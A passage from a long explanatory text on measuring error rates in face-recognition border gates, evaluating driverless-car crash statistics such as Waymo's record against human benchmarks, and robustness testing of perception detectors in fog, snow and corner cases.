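| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% | 2 |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% | 3 |
| Visa and border pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% | 6 |
| Visa and border, head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% | 16 |
| Two border pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% | 17 |
| Border and kiosk pictures | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% | 4 |

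With good photographs, the authority loses little by using a mediocre algorithm. As the pictures get worse, the gap between the best and the median algorithm widens. On the kiosk pictures, even the best algorithm fails for one traveller in 30. The FMR limit in that test is ten times looser than in the other border tests, so the pictures must be the main cause of the failures.

The example gate probably falls between the visa–border and border–kiosk tests, because it has a good portrait from the passport chip but takes the live picture automatically. With 50,000 travellers a day, it would send 70 genuine travellers to an officer at the best visa–border error rate, and 1,670 at the best border–kiosk rate. The authority can therefore gain more by improving its cameras than by replacing a good algorithm with the best one.

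The median is also a low standard. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 the algorithm in 112th place on border pictures had an FNMR of 1.08%, less than a quarter of the October median. So the fact that NIST has tested an algorithm is no recommendation, and Grother stresses that the evaluation is not a certification. A buyer should ask for the results of the exact version on offer.

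The lowest error rates have changed little since March 2023. According to Neurotechnology, the best FNMR for visa and border pictures was 0.16% then, compared with 0.14% now, and the best for two border pictures fell from 0.32% to 0.28%. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Ageing is less of a problem for adults than one might expect, since the best result for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart is as good as for mugshots in general. This is reassuring for adults with nine-year-old passports, but it doesn't apply to a teenager whose photo was taken in childhood.

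### One threshold for every group

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. Only the police photographs had a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

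False match rates (FMRs) often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false non-match rates (FNMRs) usually varied by less than a factor of 3. On high-quality application photographs, most algorithms had their highest FMRs for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and their lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. FMRs were also higher for children and the elderly.

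These results concern recognition. Grother and colleagues point out that much of the public discussion of bias cites two studies of software that classifies people by gender. That software performed poorly on black women, but the studies did not test whether software could match two pictures of the same woman.

More recent results show the same pattern in a strong algorithm. Grother gives FMRs for men aged 20 to 35 using software from Innovatrics, which Biometric Update lists among the most accurate developers. At a single threshold for everyone, with an overall FMR of about one in 33,000, the rate is one in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, one in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam, and one in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. For a man born in Poland and one born in Ghana, it is at most about one in a million. An impostor with a compatriot's passport is therefore about 15 times as likely to get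 through if he is from Ghana as if he is from Poland.

Some studies miss such differences because they set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same FMR, and then compare FNMRs. A real gate applies one threshold to everyone, so testers have to report both error rates for each group at that threshold.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, now does this for the algorithms in the one-to-one test. To measure the FMR, it compares high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003. It lists the best and worst rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and several summary measures.

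The summary measure can change the impression considerably. For the three rates above:

- The worst rate is about 15 times the best.
- It is 2.5 times the geometric mean (the cube root of the three rates multiplied together).
- It is only 1.5 times the ordinary average, because the two high rates dominate that average.

A supplier could honestly quote any of these numbers. An authority that adopts NIST's 25% limit on differences between groups therefore has to specify the measure and the pairs.

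### Causes in the algorithm and in the photograph

The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Too little light loses detail in dark skin, and too much loses it in fair skin. If nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs their faces at an angle. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. These differences arise when an algorithm gives systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers in one group than in another, which can happen when the training data contain too few people from the higher-scoring group.

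The 2019 results fit this explanation. In the police pictures, which photographers had taken with a setup designed for all skin colours, black people had the lowest FNMRs. In the lower-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern of false matches, with low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affects these rates. But Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and the police and border pictures showed different people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

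The two errors have different remedies. If the gate refuses too many dark-skinned travellers, the authority should check its lamps and exposure first. If it accepts too many impostors from one region, better lighting will hardly help, and the authority needs a better-trained algorithm or a higher threshold. A higher threshold means more refusals for everyone. Grother and colleagues considered separate thresholds for different users but rejected the idea.

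Bad photographs can cause false matches as well as refusals. Grother shows that a face picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger, and that turning the head raises both error rates. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which recognition can be expected to work, and gives limits of about 5 degrees for turning or nodding the head and 8 degrees for tilting it sideways. The gate should check the picture first and take another if it falls outside such limits.

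### Twins

Tests with random strangers almost never compare twins with each other. According to Grother, 0.7% of the US population are identical twins. A random group of 2,450 Americans would include about 17 of them, but hardly ever both members of a pair. At the example gate, the same share would mean 350 identical twins a day, each of whom could perhaps use their twin's passport.

Face recognition gives twins unusually high similarity scores, and Grother lists them first among the exceptions to reliable recognition. Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID phone unlocking, but warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. NIST (2022) published a separate report on how well verification algorithms distinguish identical and fraternal twins, because an ordinary FMR does not measure this.

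Few twins will try to cross a border with each other's passports, so the problem is small for the gate. It is much larger for a country that searches its records for duplicate identities. At the US rate, a population of 100 million would include 350,000 pairs of identical twins. A stricter threshold would separate few of them. Grother and colleagues suggest research into combining face and iris recognition, which could help because even identical twins have different irises.

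### From one comparison to a search

If a search for a person who isn't in the database makes N independent comparisons, each with a false match rate (FMR) of p, it produces N × p false candidates on average. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of 1.6 million people produces about 1.6 false candidates on average. The chance of at least one false candidate is 80%, using the same calculation as in the earlier example of 10,000 strangers.

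The FMR would have to be about one in 1.6 billion to reduce false alarms to one search in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 4.8 billion independent comparisons without an error.

Police often search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, even if the person is not in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them is the person. Mistakes at this stage have contributed to wrongful arrests.

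The composition of the database matters as well as its size. Suppose it contains 10,000 men aged 20 to 35 born in Vietnam and 10,000 born in Poland. At the Innovatrics threshold described above, a search for an unlisted man from Vietnam would produce, on average, about six false candidates from the Vietnamese group, compared with 0.4 from the Polish group for an unlisted man from Poland.

NIST measures the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one false candidate. In its examples, this share is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as high for West African women. But the database contains 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. If false alarms increase in proportion to the number of women from the same region, adjusting for these numbers changes the ratios to about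 60 and 50. East Asian and West African women would then face a similar risk per comparison, although the raw ratios differ tenfold. With another algorithm, no group of women had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

The calculations above treat a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons. NIST cautions that some search algorithms work differently and that their errors, including differences between groups, need separate tests. Grother and colleagues found some algorithms whose false alarm rate hardly changed with database size, and some for which they could not detect a difference in false alarms between groups. The formula's estimates would be too pessimistic for these algorithms.

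### Testing at the gate itself

NIST's evaluation measures how an algorithm performs on NIST's pictures. It does not test the algorithm with the gate's own cameras, the terminal's lighting or the people who travel through it. The 2019 study did not examine how people interact with the camera, and some of the algorithms it tested were prototypes that were not for sale. The error rates above do not cover masks or morphed portraits, which need separate tests.

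Grother and colleagues therefore advise owners to measure their own algorithm on their own pictures, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. Britain's National Physical Laboratory did something similar for the police when it assessed one algorithm from the company Idemia in an operational setting, measuring its accuracy and differences between groups (NPL, 2025).

To estimate the FNMR, the authority needs to record enough refusals of genuine travellers. With an FNMR of 1%, 10,000 genuine travellers produce about 100 refusals, which gives an estimate accurate to within about 20% of its value. The example gate handles that many people in a few hours. A group that makes up 1% of travellers produces only about five refusals a day, so reaching the same accuracy for that group takes 20 days. The trial should also cover different seasons and times of day, because low sun through a window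 may affect the pictures for only an hour.

The authority can estimate the FMR without any impostors by comparing each traveller's live picture with other travellers' chip portraits, much as the Entry/Exit System does. It can do this only if the law allows it to keep the pictures long enough. With 2,450 travellers, this gives about 6 million comparisons, though again they are not independent. To learn about lookalikes, the authority should calculate a separate rate for pairs of the same sex, similar age and same region of birth.

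Finally, the FNMR applies only when there are two usable pictures to compare. If the camera fails to get a usable picture of 3% of travellers and the software then rejects 1% of the rest, about 4% go to an officer. An authority that looked only at the FNMR would expect about 1%.

Second attempts reduce the number, but like neighbouring camera frames in the taxi, they are not independent, because some causes of failure, such as an old portrait, remain. If 2% of first attempts fail and half of those failures have such a lasting cause, at least 1% of travellers will still fail. The international testing standard reserves the terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" for complete transactions, which may include several attempts. A supplier's false reject rate after three attempts can therefore be much lower than a competitor's FNMR after one, even if the competitor has the better software.

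## Measuring the safety of a driverless car

The example gate handles 50,000 travellers a day, so the border authority can measure most of its error rates within a few weeks. Traffic deaths are so rare that a taxi company may need many years to learn whether its cars cause fewer than human drivers do. Developers therefore also test the detector alone on labelled images and the whole car in simulation.

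### Precision, recall and overlap

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported pedestrians that are real. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the detector reports 950, of which 900 are real, its recall is 90% and its precision is about 95%.

To count these, testers have to decide when a predicted box matches a real person. They usually use intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. They share 750 pixels and cover 1,250 in total, so the score is 0.6. A common pass mark is 0.5, so this box would count as a match. If the box were 10 pixels off, the score would be 0.33, and the tester would record both a missed pedestrian and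 a false detection, even though the detector had responded to the person.

These scores give every pedestrian equal weight, however far away. Suppose two detectors have the same precision and find the following numbers of people.

| Distance | Pedestrians in the test | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 metres | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| About 100 metres | 900 | 720 | 810 |
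| All | 1,000 | 819 (82%) | 900 (90%) |

Detector B has better recall, but it misses ten of the nearby people, while A misses only one. At 36 km/h the taxi needs 8.3 metres to brake, so if someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the taxi has 0.17 seconds to react. If the detector misses the person, the taxi will probably hit them. When a person is 100 metres away, the taxi has about 4 seconds before it must start braking, even at its top speed of 65 km/h. At ten frames a second, the detector has about 40 chances to spot them in that time.

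Mean average precision, the combined score from the stop-sign example, has the same weakness. Developers should therefore report recall separately for each range of distances, and for people in or near the taxi's path. Even then, they can't convert recall into a number of crashes, because crashes also depend on the lidar, the planner, the brakes and the pedestrian. Measuring how often the whole car crashes requires driving it.

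### How many miles a proof would take

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

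To show that a car is better than human drivers, a tester needs enough deaths to distinguish the improvement from chance. If h is the human rate per mile and r is the car's true rate, the required distance is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a car that is 20% better, r is 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, n falls to 5 billion miles, but the chance of detecting the improvement falls to 50%. Because the formula divides by the square of h − r, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

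| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to prove safety before release. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot services, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

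The website Driverless Future objects that this reasoning focuses too much on deaths. Crashes of different severity are correlated, so a car that is much better than people at avoiding injuries is probably also better at avoiding deaths, and testers can measure injuries far sooner. The website also argues that motorway miles are easier than city miles, so intersections passed might be a better unit than miles. The failure rate is also not constant, because a developer can correct a fault in every car after one crash.

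The correlation argument is a persuasive reason to look at injuries, but it doesn't give a death rate. To calculate one, a tester would have to know what fraction of a driverless car's injury crashes are fatal, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction as for human drivers. Software updates can also change the car's safety, since an update can remove a fault from the whole fleet overnight or introduce a new one just as quickly.

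### Simulation and scenario tests

A simulator can present rare dangers far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose that once every 100,000 kilometres, a person steps out from behind a parked van in front of the taxi. If the simulator stages this every 10 kilometres, 10,000 simulated kilometres contain 1,000 such encounters. If the taxi hits the person in 20 of them, its collision rate is 2% per encounter, which is one collision per 5 million kilometres at the real frequency. Observing 20 such collisions on the road would take about 100 million kilometres.

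*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that works on this principle. One model reproduces ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving, and a second adds dangerous behaviour by other road users. Each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a rear-end crash may become possible when a vehicle is within 20 metres of another that is at least 5 m/s slower. The software adjusts the probabilities as traffic develops so that the tested car meets more dangerous situations. It uses real crash data to keep the overall accident rate realistic. Sun and colleagues say that this method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Even the lower figure would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles to 11 million simulated miles.

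The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If people actually step out from behind vans once every 50,000 kilometres, the taxi's true collision rate is twice the estimate. The method is also a weaker test of the pedestrian detector than of the planner. TeraSim simulates where road users are and how they move, but a separate program has to generate the camera images. If those images have no dirt, glare or dark coats against dark hedges, the detector will miss fewer people in simulation than on a real street.

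Scenario tests put the car into particular situations, on a test track or in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but tests based on human crashes can't show mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

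### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash counts by severity and compares them with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's number | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 57 | 3 | 95% |
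| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo gives most of these results as rates. For serious injuries, the human benchmark is 0.21 crashes per million miles, which would mean about 57 crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's own rate, rounded to 0.01, and the stated reduction of 94.82% correspond to three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

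Chance could have considerably affected a count as small as three crashes. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even 8.8 is only 15% of 57, so chance can't explain the difference.

Missing records probably can't explain the low number of serious crashes either. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report, and until then the status is "unknown". If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be 13 and the upper end of the interval would be 22, still less than half the expected number.

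The figures include crashes that the Waymo car did nothing to cause. In July 2026, after the period covered here, a woman was critically injured in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, a car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this one would count as serious if the police report confirms the injury.

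Such cases seem to be common. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers Waymo's reports of 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.

### Why the same miles say little about deaths

At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers all US roads, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives figures for the urban areas where Waymo drives, excluding motorways. It counts each driver in a crash separately. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over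 222 billion miles, or about six times per 271.3 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. At least two people have since died in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after he or she ran into the back of a Waymo and was hit by another car.

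Waymo's serious category includes deaths and contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. The 95% interval is 0.2 to 7.2 for two fatal crashes and 0.6 to 8.8 for three. Both intervals include three and six, the two estimates for human drivers. The count is therefore compatible with a death rate far below that of human drivers or just as high.

The injury figures make a lower death rate likely, as Driverless Future's argument would suggest. But the ratio of deaths to injuries for human drivers is a poor basis for calculating that rate, because a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes are serious, about one in 61 compared with about one in 18 in the human benchmark. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

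### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends as much on the human rate as on Waymo's. Waymo calculates it in several steps.

1. **Roads and vehicles.** Waymo takes police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. **Location.** It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If 80% of the taxis' miles are downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.
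3. **Under-reporting.** The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the reported injury rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. **Vehicles instead of crashes.** A crash between two human drivers counts twice, once for each vehicle, because Waymo's own rate also counts vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Anyone who compared Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would make it look much worse than it is.

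Correcting for under-reporting makes only a moderate difference. Without the correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate would fall from 82% to 74%.

Location matters more, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for human drivers. Correcting their figure by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 1.9, still less than a third of Waymo's. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources agree almost exactly after the same correction.

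The remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes mainly from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where it drives. Waymo's weighting is more appropriate for its taxis, but its claimed 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that choice. Compared with a human rate of 1.9, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of about 64%.

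Waymo can't adjust for everything. For example, the available mileage data don't distinguish between day and night, although human drivers crash more often late at night. If the taxis do an unusually large share of their driving at night, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates the improvement.

### Company reports to the regulator

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact. The reporting threshold is now closer to the one for police reports. Researchers can use the public files to repeat Waymo's calculations, and NHTSA can act against companies that report incorrectly, but the companies write the crash descriptions themselves.

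Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo. This matches police data, which also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, but it can exclude a crash that a Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI describes such a crash from October 2025. After a routing error, a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways stopped in a lane of US 101. A driver steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The article mentions no contact with the Waymo, so the crash would not count. The benchmark also excludes freeways.

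Injury figures also depend on how many people are in the vehicles. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison with human drivers, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Having fewer people hurt is a real benefit, but the part due to empty cars doesn't come from better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes caused injuries, compared with 44% when the driverless vehicle was occupied and 66% for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between the driverless and human shares. They can't account for all of Waymo's improvement, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

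### Independent checks and critics

Waymo's researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers could check the reasoning, but the study came from the company whose cars it evaluated.

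Teoh and colleagues, who are independent of Waymo, used a different method. They read the federal reports on 977 incidents and excluded those on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

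The two methods agree, which strengthens Waymo's claim, although Teoh and colleagues' judgements are subjective and they still relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions. The results varied by city, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but the sample there was small.

Their study also found that other vehicles ran into Waymos from behind at a rate 40% lower than for human drivers. The interval extends slightly above the human rate, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign that Waymos are hit more often because they brake too often, as some have suspected. The sample is too small to draw a conclusion about pedestrian crashes. Only one Waymo crash involved a pedestrian, and the interval runs from 97% fewer such crashes than human drivers have to 69% more.

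Jang compares the mix of crash types rather than the crash rate, so the comparison can include every company that files reports. Of 2,450 incidents between 2021 and 2026, 828 fall within the years for which national data on human drivers exist. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also make up a much smaller share. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12% as often as they are hit from behind.

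A change in the mix of crash types doesn't show that driverless cars crash less, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled. But the results fit Kusano and colleagues' finding that Waymo's crash rates fell most at intersections.

Jang used a language model to classify the companies' descriptions of crashes. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang attributes the difference to how the companies framed the events, and therefore relied on the contact records for the rear-end result.

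Other critics object to the comparison with human drivers. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, that there are few severe crashes to compare, and that Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers' doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard. Waymo compares its cars with a model of such a driver in simulation, but nobody can calculate these drivers' crash rate on real roads without knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody knows that.

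### The detector, the next release and the next city

Seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93 is a strong result for Waymo's sensors, planner, speeds and choice of streets combined, but it doesn't measure the camera network's error rate. In the earlier example, other safeguards prevented 99 out of 100 collisions after the detector missed someone. A detector that became ten times worse might add very few crashes until the lidar failed too, so developers have to keep measuring the detector's misses directly.

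The total also combines many software versions. If a new release drove 10 million miles at Waymo's present crash rate, it would have about 0.1 serious crashes. A release five times as dangerous would have about 0.55, and would still have a 58% chance of having none. Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. Over the same distance, a release at the present rate would have about seven injury crashes, and one twice as dangerous would have about 13. The safer release would have 13 or more only about one time in 50. But people would already have been hurt by then, so developers have to test each release before it carries passengers.

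Waymo's data also can't show how its taxis would cope with winter in a new city such as Boston, because the data include no appreciable snowfall. Even millions of miles in one city may be too few for a conclusion. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which it lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, but even at that rate there is a 15% chance of seeing none.

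Insurers estimate the risk in a city by combining its own record with the average for other cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 116 million Waymo miles in four urban areas, more than 90% of them in three of the areas. A city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the wider average received the rest. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk, so even a long record in one city applies only partly to the cars driving there today.

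### What other operators publish

The same comparison can't be made for Waymo's competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. These counts include crashes with a human supervisor on board. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell whether it had few crashes because its cars were safe or because its fleet was small.

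Crash reports need careful handling because companies record the driver of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in Jang's comparison period therefore returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company.

Towing is also a poor indicator of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car because a minor bump has damaged a sensor or because the car can't continue by itself.

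Teoh and colleagues recommend that the regulator require every company to report its miles by month and location, and separately for driving with and without a human supervisor. They also want standard injury categories and an end to reports with the whole description blacked out. Until then, a city that is considering a different company's taxis should require the company to report its mileage data as a condition of the permit.

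## Testing with unusual and deceptive inputs

Waymo's crash rate over 271.3 million miles reflects the situations its taxis met, weighted by how often they met them. A situation that came up twice hardly affects the rate, even if the taxi handled it badly both times. An average is even less informative about inputs that somebody chooses. If a certain mask opened the face gate every time, the false match rate (FMR) would stay the same because ordinary travellers don't wear the mask, but an impostor who learned about it would get in on every attempt.

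Even without a mask, an impostor is more likely to pass face verification by using the passport of someone demographically similar. In a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test covered in Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the median system's false match rate (FMR) was about 11 times as high for demographically similar pairs as for random ones.

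A sensible order is to test natural variation such as fog, then rare scenes, then deliberate deception. If a detector already misses people in drizzle, testers learn little from a successful attack on it.

### Fog, snow and lost sensors

A corruption benchmark alters labelled recordings with a program and measures how far a detector's score drops. The scenes and labels stay the same, so only the alteration can explain the drop. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results for 27 corruptions, some on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The table gives the mean average precision, as a percentage, of three detectors in simulated weather. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports many of the same scores and shows which sensors each detector uses.

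| Simulated weather | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 67.2 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 67.1 |

The camera detector's score is 86% lower in snow than in sunlight. Its average of 26 over the four conditions does not show that it is almost useless in snow. The score of the detector that combines camera and lidar barely changes, so adding lidar has the clearest effect of the defences here.

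But these results may overstate how well lidar handles bad weather, since the lidar detector does slightly better in snow than in sunlight. According to *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), the benchmark simulates fog by removing lidar points depending on their distance, rain by removing random points and shifting others, and snow by also adding false points. It doesn't simulate slush covering the lidar's window.

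Recordings of real fog are a useful check. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) adds 442 samples from northern Europe, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres. At 65 km/h the taxi has to detect a person from 49 metres away to stop in time, so a better camera detector would not be enough in the thickest of this fog. With the same 1.2-second response, the taxi would have to slow to about 35 km/h to stop within 20 metres.

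Researchers also simulate sensor failures by switching off the lidar, narrowing its field of view or removing camera images. One defence is to train the network with missing sensors. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, the network trains without lidar a quarter of the time and without cameras another quarter, so it can't rely on either. *MambaFusion* credits similar training with helping its detector cope with incomplete sensor coverage, but the detector also has a new design, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

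To check that a network has not merely learned the benchmark's own effects, *RESBev* (2026) uses five disturbances for training, including fog and lost frames, and adds five new ones for testing, including snow, darkness and a failed camera. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) is stricter, because its main tests use detectors trained only on clean recordings, and some of these tests corrupt the camera and lidar data at the same time. Such joint failures matter a great deal for the taxi, because its limit on missed pedestrians relied on the other safeguards working.

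### Unusual vehicles and flooded roads

Corruption changes how a scene looks, but the contents of a scene can also be unusual. A lorry may be carrying traffic lights, or a tow truck may be pulling a car that faces backwards. Researchers call such scenes corner cases.

A flooded road is a particularly difficult test. The geometric lidar program from earlier brakes for anything solid above the road surface, but water is flat. Calm water can also reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, and a camera can't measure its depth. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as passing, for example stopping before any standing water whose depth the taxi can't determine. Flooded roads have already led to a recall, which a later section describes.

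*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of corner cases, 87 of which proposed ways to find or generate them. Methods for finding them usually combine a simulator with a search. For example, in a simulated scene with a man pushing a cart, the program can vary his speed, his distance and the height of the sun.

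1. The program runs the scene and records the smallest gap between the taxi and the cart, say 3 metres.
2. It changes the numbers a little and runs the scene again.
3. It keeps changes that make the gap smaller, and continues until the taxi hits the cart or the search runs out of time.

This search can find a failure in far fewer runs than random variation would. But it doesn't give a crash rate, because it deliberately favors scenes likely to cause failures. It also varies only what the developers built into the scene, so if the simulator has no water, the search can't find failures caused by flooding. The limitations that Shimanuki and colleagues found in the literature include unrealistic scenarios and the gap between simulation and reality. They also point out that leading companies keep much of their methodology secret, so outsiders can't easily check which scenes a taxi has been tested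 in.

Pavlitska and colleagues recommend more varied training data and out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input differs from the training data. If it does, the taxi can slow down even if it can't identify the object. Developers have to test this check with objects they did not use to build it. Pavlitska and colleagues also consider attackers who deliberately put an unfamiliar object in front of a car, creating a scene that would rarely occur by chance.

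### Adversarial examples

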